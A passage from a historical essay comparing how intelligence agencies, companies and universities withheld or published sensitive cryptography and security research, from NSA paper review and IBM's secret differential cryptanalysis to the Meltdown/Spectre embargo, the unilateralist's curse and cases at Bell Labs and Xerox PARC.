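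The government did have one way to silence private inventors, through their patent applications. Normally it can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it, but the National Academies list two exceptions, nuclear information and patent applications. In October 1977 a foundation connected to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. About six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the order included no reason, end date or route of appeal. The university's chancellor protested, newspapers took up the story, and the government lifted the order in June 1978. Three engineers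 in Seattle who wanted to sell a voice scrambler received a similar order and waited until October for relief.

The RSA paper and Davida's device were both university work, but a secrecy order could apply only to the device, because it was in a patent application. In practice, secrecy orders should affect companies more often than universities, because industrial scientists apply for patents far more often than academics do. Someone counting the orders could then wrongly conclude that company inventions were more dangerous or that companies were more careful, when companies had just filed more applications.

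Agencies can also disagree with each other about secrecy. In July 1986 Shamir, by then at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, and two colleagues applied for a US patent on a way of proving one's identity without revealing the secret behind it. The US Army requested a secrecy order, which was issued in January 1987, after the three had already lectured on the work in Israel, Europe and the United States. The order required them to warn every American who had heard about it, and a conference committee had to consider destroying its copies of the paper. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter telephoned the NSA, and within two days the order was lifted. Landau found that Shamir and others believed the NSA had intervened to lift it, though the agency would not comment. If they were right, two parts of the Defense Department disagreed about whether the result needed to be kept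 secret.

### How many papers the NSA changed

After the draft law failed, Inman turned to persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents US universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members were mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of cryptography papers, partly because the members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, could not judge how much secrecy the country needed.

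In early 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send the NSA a manuscript when they sent it to a journal. The NSA would promptly suggest changes, deletions or delays and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers were free to ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that weak commercial codes put the country at greater risk than open research did, and that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one.

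Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had handled about 46 papers, found security implications in two, and resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Landau gives 35 papers, with "minor changes" suggested in two. Neither explains the difference, but with either total the share with a problem was around 4 to 6 percent. By January 1988 the total had passed 500. The NSA would no longer give exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had withheld work from publication at the agency's request.

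These rates aren't directly comparable with the much lower rate at the microbiology journals in the previous section, where authors made minor changes to four of 16,000 papers. Every paper sent to the NSA was about cryptography, whereas most microbiology papers have nothing to do with weapons. The NSA was also an expert reader with its own interest in the outcome. Wallerstein points out that cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, so one agency could read a substantial share of the field.

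Review hardly slowed the universities down. MIT sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment. This counts as consulting an outsider, but it gave the NSA no time to object before other people had the paper. The NSA disliked simultaneous review for this reason and worried about a "blockbuster" paper being released before it could object. MIT objected when the NSF later wanted to make review a condition of a grant. That condition, first attached to an award to Adleman in December 1980, required the grantee to let the NSF examine potentially classifiable results and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT negotiated different wording for Rivest.

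Inman told Stanford Magazine that the arrangement lasted about a decade and fell apart as uses for cryptography multiplied. By then, companies were doing more of the research, and the NSA's objections to a paper Merkle wrote at Xerox led to one of the last disputes of the period.

Inman's fears did not come true on the scale he expected, because for years few people outside governments wanted strong encryption. He now says the right question would have been how quickly researchers could supply systems to protect private information. Hellman, who argued the other side, would still have done most of the same things, but recalls following his ego in the heat of the dispute rather than working out what was right. The universities' openness may therefore have turned out well without coming from a careful weighing of the risks.

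### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the Weizmann Institute

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to protect messages from cash machines. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and sixteen rounds. Each round combines bits of the message with bits of the key and feeds the results, six bits at a time, into lookup tables called S-boxes, which each return four bits.

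Differential cryptanalysis attacks ciphers of this kind by comparing pairs of messages. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains the trick. Suppose *a* and *b* are the same six bits in two different messages, and *k* is the unknown part of the key. Writing ⊕ for the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

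The key cancels out, so an attacker who knows how the two messages differ also knows how the inputs to the S-box differ. Some output differences from the S-box are more likely than others. In one DES table, for example, a certain input difference gives the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs. An attacker can chain such likely differences through the rounds, have the target machine encrypt huge numbers of message pairs, and look for a pair whose encrypted versions differ as predicted. That pair gives clues to the key.

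Coppersmith, who worked on DES, wrote that IBM's team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". The team designed the S-boxes to resist it, partly by ensuring that, for any nonzero input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs with that difference produced the same output difference. As a result, an attacker using this technique would have to get the target to encrypt more than 10¹⁴ chosen messages, which Coppersmith calls infeasible.

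IBM published the whole cipher but not its design criteria, which would have revealed the attack. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and Coppersmith says that after discussions with the NSA the concern was national security. Publishing the criteria would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. IBM had given the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence a similar account in 1977–78, saying that NSA testing had revealed something sensitive and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it publicly.

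Eli Biham and Shamir began investigating the technique in 1988, also at the Weizmann Institute, and published a series of papers on it from about 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to attack FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese telephone company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in another attack on FEAL in 1990. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened, eight-round DES at a conference in 1989 without revealing how it worked. Coppersmith gives no reason for the delay in explaining it, which could have been caution or a wish to finish the work or keep ahead of rivals.

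IBM therefore kept the attack secret for about sixteen years before others published it and for four more afterwards. This decision was partly the government's, so the comparison may overstate how much more cautious the company was than the academics. The NSA evaluated the design and, according to Johnson, gave the project's leader, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and worked with him directly. Biham and Shamir were outside the United States and had no such arrangement. They also published at a different time. In 1974 the attack was new and would have been useful to any country that learned it, while by 1990 den Boer and Murphy were already working along the same lines, so a further delay by Biham and Shamir would have achieved little.

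IBM's silence also passes only some of the checks for telling caution from commercial secrecy. The stated reason concerned harm, and nothing in Coppersmith's paper suggests that IBM profited from the secret. If anything, the secrecy hurt the company, because critics suspected that the unexplained S-boxes hid a "trap door" through which the NSA could read messages. Coppersmith wrote partly to end that suspicion. But IBM did not warn others who could have used the information, such as the designers of FEAL. It protected its own customers by strengthening DES, while its silence left other ciphers weak, which protected American codebreaking. Whether this counts as caution depends on whose harm matters, since publishing the attack in 1974 would have been safer for someone relying on a foreign cipher.

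The critics had some reason for suspicion, because the NSA's aims were mixed. The Senate staff found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough, but that IBM had made all the final decisions itself. According to Stanford Magazine, declassified documents later showed that the agency had wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and settled on 56. The NSA asked IBM both to keep a powerful attack secret and to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher a little easier to break by trying every possible key.

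Publishing DES without its design criteria also sped up rediscovery. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the US standards agency NIST, DES spurred the study of codebreaking because outsiders finally had a serious algorithm to examine. Academics worked out several of the hidden S-box criteria by studying the published tables.

### Meltdown and Spectre under one embargo

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A hostile program can detect those traces by timing how long it takes to read different parts of memory, and use them to reconstruct data it should not have access to. Meltdown uses this effect to read the operating system's protected memory, while Spectre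 uses it to make other programs leak their secrets. The two flaws affected most computers and phones in use at the time, as well as cloud companies' shared servers.

Jann Horn of Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for security flaws, reported the problem to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, 2017. Two other teams found Meltdown separately: Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher at the German company Cyberus Technology, and four researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria. Paul Kocher, an independent cryptographer, also found Spectre, working with researchers from several universities and the company Rambus. Every team told the chipmakers privately and agreed to wait until January 9, 2018, when they planned to publish together.

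They were following the ordinary procedure of coordinated disclosure. The finder privately sends the maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the two agree on a date to release the repair and the details together. Other companies that have to repair something learn about the flaw under the same embargo. Most finders set a deadline, because without one the maker can postpone an expensive repair indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days. Project Zero normally allowed 90, but it gave the chipmakers about seven months because the fault was in the hardware and operating system makers had to write new software to work around it.

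Graz and Google differ in form as much as any two organizations in this comparison, yet both decided to wait and gave the same reason. A university group that delays a paper normally risks losing credit to a rival, but under coordinated disclosure the teams shared the announcement, and the official papers and websites named them all. Google also needed time to repair its own cloud servers and phone software, which the flaws exposed, before attackers learned what to look for. The Graz team had no customers to protect, so its cooperation is better evidence that the field's norms, and the credit they guarantee, can produce caution without a commercial interest.

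Project Zero kept quiet for seven months, while the Graz and Cyberus teams, which reported Meltdown only in late 2017, waited a few weeks. Graz might not have waited as long as Project Zero if it had found the flaw first. The comparison also leaves out anybody who found the flaws and never told the chipmakers.

The companies and the finders published on January 3, 2018, six days earlier than planned, because secrecy had broken down. Engineers had to add the main defense against Meltdown to Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read, and outsiders began to ask why a change with such large drawbacks was so urgent. On January 2, the news site *The Register* reported a serious Intel flaw, and other researchers started to reproduce it. In July 2017, Anders Fogh, a researcher at the German security firm G Data, had published a blog post about a failed attempt at nearly the same attack.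 He was outside the embargo and apparently did not know of Horn's report. Cyberus's researchers followed up on his post, which pointed them toward the flaw the companies were keeping secret.

The embargo also let the chipmakers decide whom to warn. The volunteers who maintain FreeBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaws only in late December. Intel told some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government. Intel and Alphabet, Google's parent company, later told Congress that they had not alerted the government's computer emergency team before the news became public. Intel said this was because nobody appeared to have exploited the flaws.

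### How governments decide about the flaws they hold

A company or university that reports a flaw is usually deciding how long to wait before publishing. An intelligence agency has to decide whether to report it at all, because it may want to use the flaw to spy on foreign targets. The agency loses that tool if it tells the maker, but keeping quiet leaves its country's citizens exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

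In the United States, officials weigh this choice in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the maker submits it to a board with members from intelligence and defense agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. The NSA provides the secretariat. Board members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If they keep a flaw secret, they review the decision each year. Flaws that reach the government under certain agreements with foreign partners or private companies don't go through the process.

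The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the software flaws that went through its internal review. That percentage doesn't show how long the agency had used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the undisclosed ones were. One it kept, known as EternalBlue, affected Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it, then published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch the month before, but many organizations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

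Outsiders cannot tell a flaw that an agency is keeping secret from one held under an embargo, but only the embargo ends with a repair. Like a company keeping a trade secret, the agency gains a private advantage from others' ignorance, though it can also claim, sometimes correctly, that this advantage protects the public. White House officials said that the NSA had not known about Meltdown or Spectre, so those flaws cannot be used to compare an agency with the other finders.

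| Finder | Who decided | What stayed secret | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ, public-key cryptography | The agency | Everything | Early 1970s to 1997 | Protecting codes and intelligence |
| Stanford and MIT, public-key cryptography | The researchers, with legal advice | Nothing, apart from MIT's pause in mailing | A few months at most | Risk of prosecution |
| Davida, encryption device | The Patent Office, at the NSA's request | The invention | About two months in 1978 | National security |
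| IBM, differential cryptanalysis | IBM, after talks with the NSA | The attack and the design criteria | 1974 to 1994 | National security |
| Biham and Shamir, differential cryptanalysis | The researchers | The method, at first | From 1989 to about 1990 | Not recorded |
| Google, Meltdown and Spectre | Google and the chipmakers | All details | June 2017 to January 2018 | Time for repairs |
| Graz, Meltdown | The researchers and the chipmakers | All details | A few weeks to January 2018 | Time for repairs |

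In the table, an agency and a company stayed silent longest, but the company, IBM, did so at the agency's request. Google, which had no government request, behaved like the university that found the same flaw. In this small sample, ties to an intelligence agency and the habits of a field account for more of the variation than legal form does.

### The least cautious holder decides

When several groups hold the same secret, any one of them can make it public. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each group makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether publishing would do more good than harm, and publishes if it expects more good. If publishing would actually do more harm, the chance that at least one group overestimates the benefit and publishes grows with the number of groups, even though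 they all mean well.

If five groups decide independently and each has a 90 percent chance of withholding, the probability that all of them withhold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The probability that someone publishes is therefore:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If each group independently withholds a discovery 90 percent of the time, the risk that at least one releases it is 10 percent with one group and 65 percent with ten. To keep the risk at 10 percent with five groups, each would have to withhold about 98 percent of the time.

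The lowest level of caution among the groups matters more than the average. If four groups each have a 99 percent chance of withholding and a fifth has a 50 percent chance, the average chance of withholding is 89 percent, but there is a 52 percent chance that at least one group publishes. A government that makes its own laboratories and contractors stricter achieves little if a capable group abroad has no reason to wait. For the NSA, Biham and Shamir were such a group.

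Real groups read the same papers and share many norms, so their decisions aren't independent and they tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same decision, the chance of publication would stay at 10 percent. An embargo reduces the risk in a similar way by replacing separate decisions with a single date, as the finders of Meltdown did. The NSA's review system was a weaker attempt to do the same thing, because any author could refuse.

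Groups can only decide together if they know about each other. GCHQ's secrecy prevented this, because Hellman could not have consulted people whose work was unknown outside the agency. An organization that tells no one it holds a dangerous result reduces the chance of a leak, but it also cannot persuade the next finder to wait.

The unilateralist's curse does harm only if withholding was the better choice. If the cautious groups have all overestimated the danger, a less cautious group corrects their mistake by publishing. Inman's later view of public-key cryptography suggests that this may have happened in 1976. Electronic commerce came to depend on the idea, and GCHQ had shown no sign of releasing it.

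The same arithmetic limits what rediscoveries can tell us about the effect of organizational form. Suppose ten equally cautious groups find something, and eight of them are at universities. A university group will then publish first 80 percent of the time, because most of the groups are at universities. University researchers did publish first in both of the cryptography cases, but without knowing how many agencies and companies had the same ideas, we can't tell how much of that is because universities are less inclined to secrecy. Inman, for instance, claimed that the NSA had known about public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but gave no evidence.

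Comparing how organizations behave after someone else has published avoids this problem, because the number of other finders no longer matters by then. IBM had a reputation to defend, and one of its employees disclosed what the company had known about four years after the academics published. GCHQ took about 21 years. The secret was already out in both cases, so the gap is little evidence of how either organization would weigh a danger that still existed. It does suggest that once the original concern no longer applies, a company may have reasons to speak that an intelligence agency lacks.

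## Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

IBM and GCHQ differed in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of legal form. Comparing decisions within a single company laboratory holds legal form constant, so any variation in its conduct must have another cause. Bell Labs and Xerox PARC each faced several decisions about sensitive research, and some of the people involved later wrote about what happened.

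Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system. AT&T owned it jointly with its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. AT&T was a monopoly with regulated prices until the government broke it up in 1984. The photocopier company Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. PARC's researchers built some of the first personal computers and the Ethernet network that linked them, but Xerox had to compete with other computer companies.

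### The transistor and the telephone monopoly

In December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain of Bell Labs used a small slab of germanium to amplify an electrical signal up to 100 times. The Computer History Museum's *1947* dates the first success to December 16 and a demonstration for the laboratory's managers to December 23. Bell Labs announced the device, called the transistor, on June 30, 1948. It seemed likely to replace the vacuum tube in radios and telephone equipment, including the army's.

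The managers knew they had to tell the military first. According to PBS's *Telling the Military*, Mervin Kelly, one of the laboratory's leaders, hoped the army would not want to classify the work but knew it might. On June 23, a week before the announcement, research director Ralph Bown demonstrated the transistor to a group of officers. Brattain recalled in 1974 that the officers "had to take action if they wanted to stop it". The officers took no action, and the press conference went ahead.

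Bell Labs consulted an outside body before release, but only late and on terms that counted silence as consent. The army was more concerned about harm than the laboratory was. Ordinary preparations explain the rest of the six-month gap. PBS's *The Big Announcement* lists the patents first among the matters Bell Labs had settled before telling the world.

Western Electric then licensed the transistor widely. In April 1952 it taught its manufacturing methods to engineers from dozens of companies, some of them foreign, that had each paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. Sharing the technology did not threaten AT&T's income, which came from telephone service, because no rival could use a transistor to take its telephone customers. Better components from any supplier would also improve its network.

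AT&T also had a legal reason to share its technology. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. They settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications. It also had to license its existing patents to nearly any US company without royalties, and its future patents at reasonable rates.

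The 1956 consent decree, often credited for Bell Labs' openness, only partly explains it. Bell Labs announced the transistor in 1948, before the government's antitrust lawsuit against AT&T, and issued the first licences in 1952, before the decree. The lawsuit may have encouraged that licensing, and the decree turned a policy into an obligation. Neither required Bell Labs to publish papers, and neither concerned misuse. AT&T's monopoly removed much of the usual commercial motive for secrecy, so when Bell Labs did withhold something, the reason was probably not commercial.

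### Shannon's theory of secrecy

During the Second World War, the Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon worked out a general theory of how secure a cipher can be. He set it out in a 1945 report, which the government classified as Confidential. The public version, *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, appeared in the company's technical journal in October 1949, with a note that the report "has now been declassified".

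One result shows why codemakers and codebreakers would both want the theory. Shannon asked how much encrypted text an eavesdropper needs before only one solution makes sense. For many ciphers the answer is roughly:

number of letters ≈ *H(K)* / *D*

Here *H(K)* measures the number of possible keys, and *D* measures how predictable the language is. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), and *H(K)* is the logarithm of that number, about 27. English has a *D* of about 0.7, so the eavesdropper needs around 38 letters. Shannon's text gives 30 because of an error in the logarithm that Diffie later pointed out. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy is possible, but only with at least as many keys as there are possible messages.

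Shannon's 1945 work on cryptography took about four years to reach the public. *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (Diffie, 2015) reports that the 1945 document contains everything in the 1949 paper and much of Shannon's 1948 paper on communication, the foundation of information theory. Shannon developed the general theory to support the work on codes, but published the civilian part first. It is unclear whether classification also delayed the 1948 paper, because Shannon was still planning a separate account of the communication theory in 1945.

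The government imposed this delay, not Bell Labs, since only a government can classify research. Once the restriction ended, the company published promptly and in full. The restriction ended within a few years of the war that had prompted it, as one would expect if the motive was caution. GCHQ used the same kind of legal power to keep its own cryptographic theory secret for more than twenty years from the early 1970s.

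### The M-209 paper

The clearest case of Bell Labs researchers withholding their own work began around 1970, when Robert Morris, a computer scientist there, acquired an M-209 from a junk shop. The US Army had used this portable cipher machine for low-level messages in the field. Morris worked out how to recover the machine's settings by hand from about 75 characters of an encrypted message, if the codebreaker also had the original text.

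Jim Reeds, who had been working on the same machine independently since he was a student, devised a more powerful statistical method that needed only the encrypted message. Dennis Ritchie, a Bell Labs colleague of Morris and a co-creator of Unix, turned it into a program and wrote most of the paper describing it. The program deciphered about half of the ordinary English messages longer than 2,000 characters and most of those longer than 2,500.

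The three submitted the paper to *Cryptologia*, a journal about codes, and agreed to send it to the NSA too. They asked the agency whether it would prefer that they not publish. The internal version is dated July 1978, before the NSA had a formal system for reviewing papers.

Ritchie recalls in *Dabbling in the Cryptographic World* that a man whom Morris called "a retired gentleman from Virginia" then came to lunch. He told them that no law prevented publication, and that many people at the NSA, himself included, thought such papers inevitable and harmless. Others there feared real problems. He said the NSA did not much care about the M-209, but Reeds's method also worked on systems that particular governments were still using, and he suggested that the authors might exercise discretion. He made no threat, but he mentioned that the NSA's own results were better and asked whether anyone would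 like a consulting contract, which would come with a security clearance.

Morris then talked to senior people at the agency and to Bell Labs management. Neither would say or write anything definite, but Ritchie found the signals "unmistakable". The three authors agreed among themselves to postpone the paper, having made no promises and received no explicit advice. Ritchie later thought they could have published without getting into serious trouble, but none of them regretted the choice. He suspected they had all sensed some firmness beneath the agency's gentle manner.

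The decision mattered more to some of the authors than to others. For Ritchie the work was an amusing sideline. Morris probably benefited from his connections with the NSA, since he later became chief scientist of its National Computer Security Center. Reeds had supplied the central idea and was by then an assistant professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, where an unpublished paper would do little for his career. A well-regarded mathematician read the paper and wrote to Berkeley in its support, but Reeds left anyway and joined Bell Labs.

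Two of the three authors worked for a company and the third, Reeds, for a university, and all agreed to wait. The university post gave Reeds the freedom to refuse the NSA's suggestion, so Reeds's agreement shows that academics do not always hurry to publish.

The paper passes the first check for caution because the visitor named a specific harm, though the harm was to American eavesdropping. The second check is whether the authors told the people who could fix the problem, and they told only the people who were exploiting it. The governments whose messages were readable were not warned. If their machines came from Crypto AG, the Swiss company later founded by the M-209's designer, Boris Hagelin, a warning to the maker might not have helped them either, because the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. As with IBM and differential cryptanalysis, whether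 the silence was caution depends on whose safety counts. It is better described as deference to an agency the authors trusted.

Subject matter explains a lot here. Morris's method for the M-209, which needed the original text, appeared in *Cryptologia* in July 1978, the month in which the suppressed paper was dated. The visitor also said that the NSA would not object to papers on the German Enigma cipher machine and similar devices. In 1984 Reeds and another Bell Labs researcher, Peter Weinberger, published an attack on a Unix encryption program, and Ritchie could not remember any difficulty in getting permission. Both published papers came from the same laboratory as the suppressed one and shared its general topic and some of its authors, but only the suppressed paper would have helped people read, or protect, messages that governments were sending at the time.

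The postponement lasted about 37 years. When Morris retired, Ritchie asked whether the NSA would still advise against publishing, and Morris said it would. Young (2015), in *NSA Museum Library has provided "Hagelin M-209 Cryptanalysis from Ciphertext Alone"*, reports that the agency refused to release its copy under the Freedom of Information Act, saying it was a private paper. The NSA's museum library then supplied a copy in December 2015. A company's paper held in an agency's files was therefore harder to obtain than one the agency had written and never classified.

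### A flaw in the Clipper chip

Sixteen years after the M-209 paper, another Bell Labs researcher published a result that the NSA would not welcome. In 1993 the US government had proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let police with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of that key.

AT&T was the government's main partner. In 1992 it had announced a telephone encryption device that used the ordinary DES cipher and had no built-in way for the police to decrypt calls. The government persuaded it to use Clipper instead and promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES devices.

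Matt Blaze, who was starting a career in security research at Bell Labs, learned of the plan from the *New York Times*. Early in 1994 a group from the NSA and the FBI came to the laboratory to answer questions. Blaze (1994), in *Notes on key escrow meeting with NSA*, described them as "surprisingly forthcoming". With the visitors' permission, Blaze and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, posted a summary on the internet. The NSA then invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him samples of Tessera, a personal computer card that used a version of the same technology. Blaze asked whether he could publish what he found, and the agency agreed.

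Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains the flaw. Before two chips could communicate, the sender's chip had to transmit a 128-bit block that would let the police recover the conversation key. The block held a 32-bit serial number, the encrypted 80-bit conversation key and a 16-bit checksum, which the receiving chip used to test whether the block was valid. The receiving chip could not test anything else because it did not have the sender's own key.

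A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The conversation would then be fully encrypted, but the block would be useless to the police. The flaw allowed anyone, including criminals, to keep the strong cipher and evade the wiretap, but it did not help anyone eavesdrop on other people.

Blaze wrote the paper in April 1994 and sent it to a few colleagues and the NSA, to avoid surprising anyone, before submitting it to a November conference. In May someone leaked it to the *New York Times*. *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping* (Markoff, 1994) ran on the front page on June 2. Four days later, Blaze (1994) announced in *Paper available via ftp* that anyone could download the draft from AT&T's research server.

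AT&T was divided. Some executives could not understand why an employee would want to publish such a finding about a system in the company's own product. Blaze recalls that Bell Labs managers defended the work whatever its effect on sales or government relations, because a scientist's job was to tell the truth. This is a grateful employee's memory from seventeen years later, but the paper's presence on a company server supports it. The sales side of the company played the result down but did not stop the paper. An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch (1994) that the finding concerned proposed extensions, not the telephone standard, and that it was better to learn a technology's limits before the government spent large sums on it.

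The NSA did not dispute the flaw. It told Markoff that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose a simpler method. In a statement that NIST has kept online, the government maintained that its researchers had known about the weakness and accepted it. If so, the designers learned nothing new from the publication, but the public did.

Blaze passes the second check better than the M-209 paper does, since only the NSA could have repaired the system. But Blaze and the NSA never agreed on an embargo. Blaze told Markoff that a few simple changes would fix the flaw, but that the government might have to start the design again. The planned conference would have given the agency about seven months, but the leak cut this to weeks.

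The contrast with 1978 is hard to attribute to the company's form. AT&T was still a business, and by 1994 it had lost the monopoly that might have made openness easier. It also had more to lose from annoying the NSA than in 1978, because it was selling the product in question. But this time the NSA had agreed in advance to publication, and the result exposed a weakness in the agency's own design, whereas the M-209 paper would have deprived it of access to other people's messages.

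### Worms at Xerox PARC

In about 1980 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox PARC wrote programs that could copy themselves from one computer to another. They called them worms, after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, which nobody can kill without destroying the network. PARC had more than 100 personal computers on one network, most of them idle at night. A worm would search for an idle machine, send it a request to restart, and then send it a copy of the program. The copies communicated with each other, and if one disappeared the others found a replacement. Shoch and Hupp used worms to display a daily cartoon, produce animation and test network connections.

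Shoch and Hupp (1982) report in *The "Worm" Programs* that they left a small worm running one night at Xerox PARC. By morning dozens of computers had crashed, and the worm soon took over each one that somebody restarted. Some of the crashed computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had worried about such an event and had built in an emergency command that told every copy to stop. The command worked, but left 100 dead machines around the building. They then wrote a "worm watcher" to shut down any worm that grew too large.

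They published all of this, including the failure, in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal. Two years earlier, in *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1980) had offered a full copy to anyone who wrote to PARC. Their paper discusses control at length but does not say whether someone might build a worm to do damage. Nobody seems to have consulted an outsider about that risk or held anything back.

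PARC's worm could not break into anything, though it is easy to call publishing the paper careless in hindsight. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student and the son of the Morris who had worked on the M-209, released a worm that disabled thousands of computers on the internet. With PARC's worm, a computer had to accept the request to restart. The worms also carried no code for writing to a machine's disk, because the researchers thought that damaging a colleague's files would be "profoundly antisocial". In Ovadya and Whittlestone's terms, the paper was more of an attention hazard than a product hazard, because it publicized the idea of a self-spreading program without supplying a weapon.

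PARC researchers therefore took care to prevent accidents in their own building but apparently gave no thought to the risks of releasing their work. In 1982 computer scientists did not customarily ask who might misuse a paper about networks, and no agency read such papers the way the NSA read those on cryptography. In 1989 PARC handled a cryptography paper quite differently.

### Merkle's encryption paper

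Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's at Stanford, was by then at PARC. DES was designed for special-purpose hardware and ran slowly in software. Merkle designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, that replaced most of DES's computation with lookups in larger tables. On a Sun workstation, the new method could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits per second. A third program, Snefru, reduced a document to a short fingerprint that would reveal any tampering. Merkle chose the tables by a public procedure so that no one could suspect a hidden trap door like the one critics had feared in DES.

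Fast, free encryption would protect ordinary computer users, but also people whose messages the NSA wanted to read. In June 1989, John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, repeated a rumor that the government had approved Snefru for use in the United States and that PARC wanted people to adopt it widely (Gilmore 1989, *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*). He also noted that the NSA was about to relax export rules for systems that only checked authenticity. Merkle's two ciphers were more sensitive because they hid information.

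On July 13 Gilmore posted the whole paper to an internet discussion group and offered printed copies for $10. Gilmore (1989), in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, explained that he did so because Merkle had telephoned to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. According to Gilmore, a division of Xerox sold a lot to the NSA, which had threatened to take its business elsewhere. No law prevented publication, and Xerox had already circulated the paper for months without conditions. Gilmore pointed out that export controls exempted published information, so selling the paper to anyone made it legal to send abroad.

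Merkle replied the same day in Gilmore's discussion thread. He was embarrassed, asked people to stop distributing the draft, and said he understood and fully supported Xerox's decision to "defer publication". He said the company had paid for the work and should decide how to use it commercially. He also denied that the NSA had ever suggested that Xerox would suffer if it published. Ritchie took Merkle's side, complaining that everyone was talking about the NSA instead of the injury to Merkle. He wrote that he had felt "a real sense of betrayal" in faintly similar situations.

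In August, the *New York Times* article *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that Xerox had shown the paper to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a computer program. Xerox executives told the newspaper that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not be published. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of a review. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, called the matter "a business decision that had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure".

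These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Merkle and Xerox denied Gilmore's allegation of a threat, but neither denied that the NSA was a Xerox customer, and Xerox itself said the agency had made its preference known. A company in that position could comply without being threatened, and one participant in the online discussion observed that companies sometimes act on pressure they have only imagined. Most likely, the NSA expressed a wish and Xerox found it convenient to comply. However, the evidence comes from interested parties, since Merkle worked for Xerox when he defended the decision and Gilmore was campaigning for free use of cryptography.

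Xerox also had a commercial reason to wait. It patented the two ciphers, receiving the US patent in March 1991, and publishing before applying can forfeit patent rights in many other countries. Xerox itself described the delay as a business matter, so it fails the first check for caution. The second check does not help, because a new cipher has no flaw to repair. Withholding the ciphers did reduce safety, since the paper advised anyone who wanted to use them to wait a year or two after publication while other cryptographers tested them.

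The third check doesn't help either, because Gilmore released the paper, so nobody can tell how long Xerox would otherwise have held it. He sent it to more than 8,000 sites, and Xerox decided not to sue. Merkle published the work under PARC's name at a cryptography conference in 1990 as *Fast Software Encryption Functions*, with the same opening. A reviewer had passed the draft to Gilmore out of concern that the NSA was restricting it, so the least cautious holder decided whether to release it, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Reeds's notes on the M-209 had also circulated privately for years, but in the 1970s no one could send them to thousands of computers in an afternoon.

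### One author at Stanford and at Xerox

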